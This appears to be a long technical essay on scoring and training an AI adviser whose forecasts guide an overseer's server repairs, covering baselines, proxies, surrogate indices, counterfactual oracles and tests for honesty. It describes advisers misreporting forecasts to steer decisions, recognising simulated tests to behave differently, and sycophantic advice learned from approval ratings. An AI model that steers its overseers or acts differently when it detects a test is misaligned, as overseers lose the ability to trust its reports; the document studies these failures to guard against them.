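In the running example, a perfect baseline for all four rows of scores cuts the standard deviation of the adviser's reward from 16 points per fault to 8. Averaging each response's scores separately achieves the same reduction, but only over a large batch, whereas a baseline reduces the noise in each reward as it arrives.

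A baseline helps an auditor much less. Even a perfect simulator only reduces the number of wipes needed to expose a 10-point misreport from 404 to 400.

The overseer's records can also soon replace a simulator that knows only the average success rate. After 100 wipes of a kind that works half the time, the observed success rate is typically within 5 percentage points of the true rate. Using the observed rate as the prediction increases the variance of 25 by only about 0.25.

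A simulator is more useful if it can distinguish individual cases. Suppose wipes work on half of all faults, but the simulator can separate faults where they work 90% of the time from faults where they work 10% of the time. The variance falls to about 9.2. Estimating the overall success rate to a standard error of 2.5 points then takes about 147 wipes instead of 400, saving roughly 25,000 units. In general, if the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the individual outcomes, rescaling them suitably removes a share ρ² of the outcome noise. Here the correlation is 0.8, which removes 64%. Halving the number of wipes would require a correlation of about 0.7.

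### How well simulators predict real experiments

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models that predict how people will respond. They usually get the direction of an effect right. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, and the effect sizes were distorted. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics field experiments, with the lowest accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These figures may be too high, because a model may have read about a published experiment during training.

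*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using only studies whose results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. The models read the researchers' registered plans and forecast the effects without simulating any participants. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

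By this measure, Astra removes about half of the squared error that an overseer with no simulator would face, and some of the remaining error is sampling noise in the studies. The intervals meant to contain 80% of the results were also well calibrated for five of the six models, containing between 75% and 83%. This is the best evidence that a current model could supply a useful baseline, though it comes from a selected sample. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt drew from the plans passed all the checks, and detailed plans may describe the studies easiest to forecast.

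Simulated people have done worse, and their answers can look realistic while the predicted effects are wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a test of 11 climate messages. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple regressions were. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, errors in the answers were only weakly correlated with errors in the effects (0.10).

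Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. An overseer that picks a simulator because its output resembles the logs could make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues more generally that informal checks like this can't rule out systematic bias.

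Telling individuals apart is even harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.20, which would remove only 4% of the outcome noise. The twins' individual answers were hardly more accurate than those of a model that knew only 14 demographic facts about each person. Their average answers missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, so they estimate those averages about as well as asking ten people would.

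Researchers who used such predictions as a baseline saw correspondingly small gains. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) combine several doubly robust estimates, one based on the experiment's own data and the others on language models. They choose the weights to minimise the variance, so a useless model gets little weight. In small samples, the variance fell by 5% to 30%, depending on the study and the comparison method. In larger samples, the gain over the standard adjustment levelled off at 2% to 3%, because the experiment's own data could by then supply almost the same predictions.

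Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that giving a simulator too much weight can make estimates worse. They simulated foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o, and the simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. They then used the simulator to try to improve estimates for individual participants that were based on only a quarter of the human data. Without the simulator, the average error was 0.086. When they estimated the simulator's weight from the data, the weight was little more than a tenth and the error was 0.085. At full weight, the error rose to 0.100.

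GPT-4o is several generations behind GPT-6 Astra, so a baseline from a current model may well do better than these two studies suggest. But even a better model can't remove the part of the outcome that nobody could predict in advance, so the overseer still has to decide how to divide a budget between simulated wipes and real ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers make the same kind of choice between human participants and model predictions.

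### Advisers that can recognise a simulation

An overseer might also present the adviser with wholly simulated faults and score its forecasts on simulated outcomes. If the adviser can tell these faults from real ones, perhaps because their logs are tidier, it can treat them differently. It could learn to match the simulator on simulated faults while still steering the overseer on real ones. High scores in the simulation would then be no evidence of honesty outside it, and a more accurate simulator wouldn't help if the adviser could still recognise it. (Whether habits from training carry over to real use is a wider question, which arises even when all the training cases are real.)

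The baseline gives the adviser no simulated faults to recognise, because every fault is real, the adviser submits its table before the draw, and the simulator affects only the calculation of the score. If the overseer needs simulated faults as well, it can copy some real ones into the simulator and compare the adviser's forecasts for each pair. A consistent difference in the forecasts for wiping would suggest that the adviser, rightly or wrongly, treats the two kinds of fault differently, and that its scores on simulated faults are a poor guide to its advice on real ones.

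## Use proxies when outcomes are late or noisy

A proxy is an earlier or easier measurement used in place of the outcome. It can shorten the wait for a score, and sometimes it makes the score less noisy. The overseer must still explore by giving every response some chance of being used, because a health check after a restart shows how the restart is going but not how a wipe would have gone.

So far, the overseer has known within an hour whether a repair worked. Suppose the company now counts a repair as a success only if the fault does not return for 30 days, and each response has the same chance of success as before. The proxy is a health check after one hour, with the same error rates as the engineer who reviewed wipes earlier. It fails 10% of lasting repairs, perhaps because the server is still warming up, and passes 20% of repairs that don't last.

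As with any biased check, an adviser scored against this one does best by forecasting the check's result, which means reporting 86.5% for a wipe instead of 95%.

### Correcting for known error rates

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction that works with any strictly proper score. With the quadratic score, it pays the same as the correction for the engineer's verdicts. Let e₁ be the chance that a success fails the check, and e₀ the chance that a failure passes it. Let S₁ be the score that the forecast would earn for a true success, and S₀ the score for a true failure. The adviser then receives

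if the repair passes: ((1 − e₀) × S₁ − e₁ × S₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

if it does not: ((1 − e₁) × S₀ − e₀ × S₁) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

To check the average, take a repair that truly succeeds. It passes the check with probability 1 − e₁ and fails with probability e₁. Weighting the two payments by these probabilities cancels the S₀ terms. The S₁ terms add to (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₀ − e₁, so the average payment is S₁. The same steps give S₀ for a true failure. The adviser's expected payment is therefore the same as if it were paid on the true outcomes, so an honest report is still its only best report.

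For example, under the quadratic score, an honest 70% forecast that a restart will last scores 0.82 if it lasts and 0.02 if it doesn't. If the check fails 10% of lasting restarts and passes 20% of those that don't last, the corrected score is 0.934 for a pass and −0.209 for a fail. The forecast then scores an average of 0.9 × 0.934 − 0.1 × 0.209 = 0.82 when the restart lasts and 0.2 × 0.934 − 0.8 × 0.209 = 0.02 when it doesn't.

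The correction adds noise. The two payments differ by (S₁ − S₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁), so the variance has the square of 1 − e₀ − e₁ in its denominator. For the restart, the variance rises from 0.134 to 0.279. The table shows how the variance grows when a repair works half the time and the check is equally unreliable in both directions.

| Error rate in each direction | 1 − e₀ − e₁ | Variance relative to the true outcome |
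|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | No correction exists |

In the last row, repairs pass the check equally often whether they last or not, so the check carries no information.

This noise can cancel the time saved. As with the engineer's reviews, exposing a 10-point misreport about wiping takes about 385 health checks instead of 80 true outcomes. If the overseer wipes 1% of servers, collecting that many checks takes nearly four years instead of about ten months, and the exploration cost rises from 8,000 to 38,500 units. Health checks would expose the misreport sooner only if the true outcome took more than three years to arrive.

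The overseer also has to know the error rates. Liu and Chen show how to estimate them without any true outcomes, from how often several independent reports agree. Suppose three health checks each have the error rates above, and 70% of repairs last. Any one check passes 69% of repairs, any two both pass 58%, and all three pass 51%. If the overseer also knows that successes are more common than failures, only one set of error rates fits these figures. But the checks must make their mistakes independently, which they won't do if they all read the same error log.

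### When the proxy flatters some actions

The correction assumes that the check makes the same errors after every response. Suppose that failures of a particular response pass the check more often than the overseer assumes, by an amount a, and that its successes fail the check more often, by an amount b. An adviser that believes the response has probability q of working then does best to report

q + ((1 − q) × a − q × b) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

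For example, a rollback might clear the error log that the check reads, so that 50% of failed rollbacks pass the check instead of 20%. The adviser's best report for a rollback is then 80% + 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 88.6%. A rollback now appears to cost 5.3 units, less than the 6 for a restart, so the overseer makes rollbacks its usual response and loses about 9,600 units a year. Dividing the score by the probability of the response doesn't help, because the error is in the measured outcome.

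If the overseer instead asks for a recommendation and pays a share of the benefit, the adviser gains directly by steering. The corrected check measures an average benefit of 14.7 units for a rollback and 14 for a restart, so the adviser recommends rollbacks, even though their true benefit is 13.

The overseer can estimate separate error rates for each response by waiting for some of the 30-day results. However, 100 exploratory rollbacks a year include only about 20 failures, so an estimate of how often failed rollbacks pass the check would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Corrections will be less reliable for responses that the overseer explores less often.

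### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. It uses data from an experiment that recorded the early measurements and who got the treatment, but not the long-run outcome. A second dataset includes both the early measurements and the long-run outcome, without recording who was treated. A model fitted to the second dataset predicts the long-run outcome from the early measurements, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated long-run effect is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups in the experiment.

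The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, after adjusting for known characteristics, treatment is as good as random. An overseer that randomises its responses satisfies this. Surrogacy means that once we know the early measurements, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. Comparability means that the early measurements have the same relationship to the outcome in both datasets. We can't tell from the two datasets alone whether these assumptions hold.

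Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, where 5,445 people took part in the trial, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and built an index from 13,725 people at three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. With only one quarter, it predicted 1.1 points. The average effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming the early gains would last would have produced an estimate nearly twice the true effect.

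The prediction was good even though a statistical test rejected comparability. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the precision came largely from the assumption.

An index can be less noisy than the outcome because it replaces each result with an average prediction. For example, 91% of restarts that pass the health check last, compared with 23% of those that fail it. Replacing each outcome with the matching figure halves the variance. This relies on surrogacy, the assumption that a repair that passes the check is equally likely to last whichever response produced it. Liu and Chen's correction instead assumes that a lasting repair is equally likely to pass the check whichever response produced it. An imperfect check can't satisfy both assumptions if the responses have different success rates.

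If the error rates are the same for every response, an index built from restarts predicts that 75% of rollbacks and 82% of wipes will last, when the true figures are 80% and 95%. The correction is better if the check is an imperfect measure of whether the repair will last. The index is better if passing the check is a step towards lasting success and the response has no other effect on that success.

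### The surrogate paradox

An action can improve the proxy and worsen the outcome, even though the two normally rise together. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose that 80% of ordinary restarts that pass the check last 30 days, compared with 30% of those that fail it. If 70% pass, 65% last overall. A forced restart passes 90% of the time, so the index predicts that 75% will last. But it also damages the disk, which lowers the chance of lasting by 20 points whether or not the restart passes. Only 55% last, which is a loss of 10 points instead of the predicted gain of 10.

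A change can improve a proxy while worsening the outcome if it harms the outcome in a way that doesn't involve the proxy. This can also happen when a hidden factor affects both the proxy and the outcome. On an online platform, for example, people with more free time may both click more and stay longer, so past data exaggerate how much extra clicks improve retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a 2024 paper on this problem, notes that a change could then raise engagement while lowering retention.

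*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Under each action, a higher proxy value must go with a better outcome. The new action must make high proxy values at least as likely as the old action does. Among cases with the same proxy value, the new action must not produce worse outcomes than the old one. The forced restart breaks the third condition, which the overseer can't check without long-run outcomes.

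Using several measurements makes the paradox less likely. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people uninterested in the product. An index that also includes time on the website would partly correct for this. A disk scan would also partly correct the measurement of the forced restart, if the overseer thought to include one.

### How often proxies lead to the right decision

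*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared early and late decisions in 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test arms. An index based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63-day result about 95% of the time. None of the changes it favoured was significantly harmful at 63 days.

The 95% figure overstates how good the index is. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule that always reported no effect would have matched that share of them. The 63-day outcome also overlapped with the index, because it was a daily average that included the same 14 days. The index identified 65% of the changes that were worth launching based on the 63-day results, and 79% of the changes it identified were worth launching by that standard. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would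 need to run about 53% more of the short experiments to make up for the missed improvements, which is feasible if each one takes two weeks instead of two months.

Results are less reassuring when the outcome is further from the proxy. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested surrogate indices on nine long-running trials in development economics. The indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, though their standard errors were about half those of the full trials. The paper did not find less bias in indices that predicted the outcome more accurately, so an overseer can't assume an index is safe because it predicts well.

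Small violations can also cause large errors that tests miss. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, applied an index to an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Its estimates were off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A test that compared the index with an estimate based partly on true outcomes detected the problem in only 11% of cases. The same test did detect the problem in an advertising experiment with 14 million users.

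Past experiments can favour the wrong proxy. If one group has, by chance, more enthusiastic users, its clicks and retention will both be high even if the change being tested did nothing. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this by choosing the winner on one part of each experiment's data and measuring its benefit on another. They estimated from 123 Netflix experiments that a new proxy-based rule would raise the total long-run gain by 33%. The evidence was suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted the rule.

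*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change direction over time, but the exceptions include changes to content quality, which matter for AI advisers. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, notably those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, and after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and increased.

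One expert also warned that proxies can be gamed. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send a notification every seven days and raise day-7 activity without improving day-60 activity. A training algorithm that tries thousands of changes will find such tricks more easily than a team. Proxies' good record at Netflix comes from ordinary product changes, so it may not carry over to an adviser trained to raise the proxy.

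### Approval as a proxy

Developers commonly train AI systems on whether people like an answer, because the benefit of the answer appears later or never becomes known. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update that was too agreeable. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) recounts that the company partly blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

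That paper also offers an explanation, which is an example of a proxy that overrates some actions. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, they are less likely to catch a wrong answer that agrees with them, so the model can earn more approval by agreeing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training strengthens the tendency to agree if agreeable answers are already overrepresented among the model's highest-rated answers.

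*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on advice directly. They trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers choosing between three products. A customer who bought nothing got a benefit of zero, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. When the training reward was the customer's rating at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the average benefit fell below zero. In one case, the adviser said two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

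When the simulated customers saw what they had bought before rating the advice, the average benefit rose above zero and satisfaction increased. In a study with human participants, this training also increased benefit and satisfaction. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be accurate as long as the adviser's words can't influence them. This independence removes the reward for overselling, but an adviser could still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

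Approval is not always a harmful proxy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a measurably sycophantic model still made people's answers more accurate on average when a question had a right answer. This suggests that flawed advice can be better than none, but the experiment didn't compare it with advice from a model trained on outcomes.

For server faults, engineers' ratings of a recommendation would probably favour the repairs they already preferred. Asking for ratings after 30 days would be better, and counting the faults that came back would be better still.

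### Following up a random share

An overseer can use a proxy without knowing its error rates if it obtains the true outcome for a random share f of cases. It first gives the adviser the ordinary score s(z) against the health check z. If the random draw selects the fault for follow-up, it adds a correction once the true outcome y is known:

s(z) + (s(y) − s(z)) / f

The overseer still divides the total by the probability of the response. The check replaces the simulator as the baseline, so the average is again the score for the true outcome, even if the check scores some responses too high. If the true outcome is late but takes no extra resources to observe, f can be 100%, and the adviser then receives only the score for the true outcome.

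For an honest restart forecast with f = 10%, the variance per restart is about 0.88 if the overseer uses the score against the check, and 1.34 if the overseer uses the average score, 0.58, instead. The check therefore reduces the variance by about a third, which is modest given that the check is right 87% of the time.

Chen recommends a closely related method for experiments. It remained reliable when the follow-ups were random and numerous enough, but failed when the treatment's effect changed over time and true outcomes were available only for the earliest participants. It was also less reliable when successes were rare. In samples of 30,000 users, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. The overseer should therefore pick its follow-ups at random from the whole period and include enough cases of each response.

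Until the corrections arrive, the adviser's rewards still favour forecasting the check. As with a simulator, the overseer can prevent this by calculating s(z) from a fixed reference table instead of the adviser's current forecasts. But the adviser's report then has no effect on its reward until the 30-day results come in, so the check reduces the noise but doesn't shorten the wait.

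## Train the AI adviser on the scores and test whether it responds

The incentive results so far assume an adviser that picks the report with the highest expected score. A language model doesn't start out that way, and training only pushes it in that direction.

A model that exactly maximised its expected score would give the same forecasts under any strictly proper rule. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on five such rules, with the same questions and settings each time, and its forecasts differed. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, fell from 11 percentage points to between 4.3 and 9.5, depending on the rule. They did only one training run for three of the rules, so part of this spread may be luck. Even so, we can't tell from a proof that honesty is optimal how close a finite training run will get to it.

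### How a trained model could learn to steer

Whether training rewards steering depends on how the algorithm compares forecast tables. Suppose the model produces eight tables for one server fault. The overseer could draw the response using a ninth table, from last week's version of the model, and score all eight on the result. None of the eight then affects which response is drawn, so the most accurate table scores highest on average, even without inverse weights. But if each table influences the draw for a different fault, tables that lead to predictable responses score higher unless the overseer applies inverse weights.

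*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes the same distinction for single forecasts that affect their own outcomes. A forecaster that optimises its forecast and the forecast's effect together will generally misreport. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average error equalled moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. If each update instead treats the chances of the outcomes as fixed, repeated updates lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions.

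Hudson's toy networks learned to steer because their training included the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Hudson lists four ways steering could arise without such training. Three came up earlier: search inside the model, selection between models, and generalisation from historical data. The fourth is that developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates, the small adjustments that ordinary training makes.

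Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found experimental evidence for selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built small tests in which a learner can improve its score by changing the data it will see later. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained populations of learners, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy in one round to make the next round's predictions easier.

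An overseer that trains several advisers and keeps the one with the best record does the same kind of selection. Selection isn't the only danger. In another test, a standard algorithm called Q-learning learned to act for future reward in three of five runs, even though it was set to value only its immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from manipulating the data went to a different learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in the small tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. An overseer can do something similar by comparing candidate advisers on the same log of faults, with the responses drawn from another adviser's tables, so that no candidate can improve its record by steering.

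Generalisation is harder to control. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a model trained on historical data never influences the outcomes it predicts during training, so training doesn't reward it for either considering or ignoring its own influence. They would like a predictor that never considers the effects of its predictions, which they call consequence-blindness. They don't know whether realistic training favours this property, or how to produce it if it doesn't.

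Forecasts for an action that never comes up in training have a similar problem. Their accuracy never affects the score, but training still changes them because the same parameters produce all four rows of the table. A model that learns to be less confident about restarts may also become less confident about wipes, whether or not that makes its forecasts for wipes more accurate.

### Learning from rare, large rewards

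Inverse weighting gives the right reward on average, but a training run contains a limited number of individual rewards. If the adviser honestly forecasts a 95% chance of success, the rewards for a wipe are as follows.

| Chance of a wipe | Reward if it works | Reward if it fails | Wipes in 6,400 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5 | −80.5 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 995 | −805 | 6 |

The last column assumes a run the size of the one on GPT-OSS-120B, which had 200 steps of 32 questions each.

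The model learns from differences in reward between its tables. Suppose some tables give a wipe a 95% chance of working, which is the honest forecast, and others give it 85%, and the overseer wipes 1% of servers. The honest forecast earns 4 points more than the other whenever a wipe works and 36 points less whenever one fails. With 64 wipes, it earns more in total about 96% of the time. With 6, it earns more only if none of them fails, which happens about 74% of the time, and in those runs a forecast of 100% would earn even more. Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

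Engineers often limit the size of each update to keep training stable, as Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). This limit shrinks the updates that contain a wipe, so it can bring back the incentive to steer, like a cap on the weights. The overseer also can't safely make up for a shortage of wipes by training on the same few repeatedly. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once because repeating questions with known outcomes led to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect memorises the results.

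Drawing responses from a separate table, as described above, is safer because it avoids the large weights. The scores then stay between −1 and 1. The forecast for wiping will still be slow to improve because wipes are rare, but no single wipe can dominate an update.

Some training methods divide by the probability automatically. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one for a model that picks an option and learns only whether that option was right, for example when it sends a message to one department. The model picks option a with probability p(a), its own estimate that a is right. Its reward is c − p(a), where c is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. The algorithm multiplies this reward by the slope of the logarithm of p(a), which is the slope of p(a) divided by p(a). On average, the update for option a is therefore

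p(a) × (c − p(a)) × (slope of p(a)) / p(a) = (c − p(a)) × (slope of p(a))

This is half the update the Brier score would give if the overseer knew the right answer for every option. But the model tries an option it rates at 0.1% only once in a thousand cases, so it is slowest to correct its mistakes about the options it rates lowest.

### A common training step that causes overconfidence

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, has the model answer each question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless, but the division can reward dishonest forecasts even when the score is proper.

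Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B to forecast whether altering a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The calibration error was 29 percentage points with the division and under 4 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so an overseer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

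Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that the division moves the forecast that training aims for. In large groups, the new target is each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. We can use this to work out what happens to the forecast for a restart. Suppose a restart works with probability q and the model's forecasts cluster closely around r. Under any smooth proper score, the scores then vary in proportion to 1 − r when the restart works and to r when it fails. The odds of the new target are therefore

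q / (1 − q) × r / (1 − r)

A model that correctly forecasts 70% is pushed towards 84.5%. Once it gets there, the target moves to 92.7% and keeps rising towards 100%. This matches a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec in which every forecast ended up at the lowest or highest value allowed.

Dividing the scores by their standard deviation also undoes inverse weighting. If all the tables in a group share one wipe, the weight multiplies both the scores and their standard deviation, so it cancels. If each of eight tables has its own fault, and only one fault ends in a wipe, the division turns the wipe's reward into about 2.6, whether it was 100 or 1,000. An overseer should therefore leave the division out, as Turtel and colleagues did for GPT-OSS-120B.

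### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a design called a counterfactual oracle, which keeps an AI's answer from influencing the outcome it is scored on. Occasionally, a random draw hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. In all other cases the reward is zero, and people read the answer only after the AI has shut down. The AI therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

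In a toy experiment, a small network forecast the profits of 26 companies. Making a forecast public raised the company's profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when nobody read its answers, but its public forecasts remained about a quarter too low. This bias shouldn't arise with server repairs if forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of response.

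The overseer still has to explore when it hides the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. If the overseer hides 4% of its forecast tables and picks one of the four responses at random each time, it is using the earlier design of scoring only the random rounds, and the exploration cost is the same 10,500 units a year.

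The overseer could instead restart the server whenever the table is hidden. If the advice would have saved an average of 0.5 units per fault, ignoring it on 400 faults loses 200 units a year, but the adviser then has a reason to be honest only about restarts. Using the counterfactual oracle therefore causes little loss when the answer will become known whatever anyone does, such as whether a disk will fail this month. Using it to compare responses loses as much as acting at random.

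An overseer that can afford two actions at once could instead fund both the research project that the AI recommends and a random one from the list, then reward the AI for how much better its choice turns out, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest. This tests the recommendation directly but requires funding an extra project every time.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the AI plans using a model where nobody reads its answers, so people don't have to ignore real advice. Its answers then depend on that model being right about what happens when they go unread. Scoring against a simulator has the same weakness.

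Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about asking an already trained predictor to make a prediction as if nobody will read it. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange has happened, such as another AI tampering with the random draw. Other AI systems might also react to what they expect the model to predict. Hubinger and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about questions that concern worlds with no powerful AI.

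The first objection is weaker if the overseer actually hides some answers and trains the model on the results, because unread answers are then a normal part of its experience. The second objection still applies if other systems respond to the adviser's expected forecasts. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second AI the same question when the first AI's answer is hidden, because the first AI would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second AI's answer.

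### What language models have learned from scores

Training on proper scores improves forecasts of real events. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 computer-generated ones, then tested it on 1,265 later questions. When seven of its forecasts were combined for each question, its average squared error was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. The calibration error fell from 8.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

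Training also caused some odd behaviour. With GRPO's division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without it. But the model trained without the division sometimes mixed Chinese and English or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. They trained it on 1,028 events up to February 2026 and tested it on events from March to May. On a scale where the worst possible error is 2, its average error fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on the test events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average errors were 0.624 and 0.497. When the trained and untrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained one's error was about 0.06 lower, so much of the gain came from turning evidence into better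 probabilities. *FutureWorld* (2026) also reports better forecasts after eight days of training on live questions.

These gains don't always carry over when a model has to work differently from how it was trained. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds a reward for correct answers to the Brier score, because the Brier score alone only weakly reflects correctness when the model has low confidence. This method gives the model news articles instead of training it to find them. When Ye and colleagues tested the method with GLM-4.5-Air, which then had to do its own searching, the error on FutureX fell to 0.583. On the other benchmark, the error rose from 0.731 to 0.765, although that increase could be due to chance.

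None of these experiments tested forecasts about untaken actions. The outcomes became known whatever the model forecast, so a false forecast couldn't prevent them from being checked. The gene experiment comes closest, because its forecasts were about the effects of an intervention. They were well calibrated even for genes left out of the training data, which suggests that training on some actions can improve forecasts about others. But the biologists had altered those genes regardless of the forecasts. An overseer's untaken actions are mostly those that the adviser has described as bad, so they may differ much more from the actions in its training data.

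### Four tests of the adviser

Asking the adviser how it would behave is unlikely to show whether it responds to the scores. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour in nine evaluations, and found a correlation of only 0.04. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did.

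The easiest test to run compares the adviser's forecasts when they can and can't affect the decision. The overseer shows the same fault to two separate sessions of the adviser, tosses a coin to decide which session's table it will use, and truthfully tells each session whether its table will count. If the adviser forecasts 70% for a restart when its table won't count and 40% when it will, it is trying to steer the decision. If forecasts for the same fault typically differ by 10 points between sessions, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average difference with a standard error of 1 point. Matching forecasts are weaker evidence that the adviser isn't steering, because one that has learned to understate its forecasts for restarts might do so in both sessions.

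A second test measures calibration at different exploration probabilities. The overseer uses rollbacks for 5% of the faults in a random half of its machines and 1% in the other half. Comparing wipes with restarts wouldn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the two differ in other ways. An adviser that responds properly to weighted scores should be equally accurate in both halves. If its error is larger where rollbacks are rarer, training has probably not given it enough evidence about them. The test costs only 300 units a year, but the observed success rates would have standard errors of about 2.5 and 5.7 points, so only a large difference would be detectable.

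The third test combines a sealed forecast with a random action. Software stores the forecast table unopened, a random number determines the response, and the overseer opens the table only after the outcome is known. This prevents the engineers from backing out after reading a bad forecast or taking more care over a repair that looks risky. Testing 100 rollbacks and 100 reroutings this way costs 500 units. The overseer can test wipes on a spare machine. The overseer should tell the adviser about the seal in a random half of the cases. If the forecasts are accurate only in that half, the adviser is honest only when it is told that it can't influence the decision.

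An adviser could pass all three tests because it was already honest before training, and the scores may have had no effect. To find out, the overseer can train two copies of the model on simulated faults with known chances of success, letting each copy's tables influence its own draws. One copy is trained on unweighted scores, which reward it for understating the chances that restarts and rollbacks will work, while the other is trained on weighted scores, which penalise that lie.

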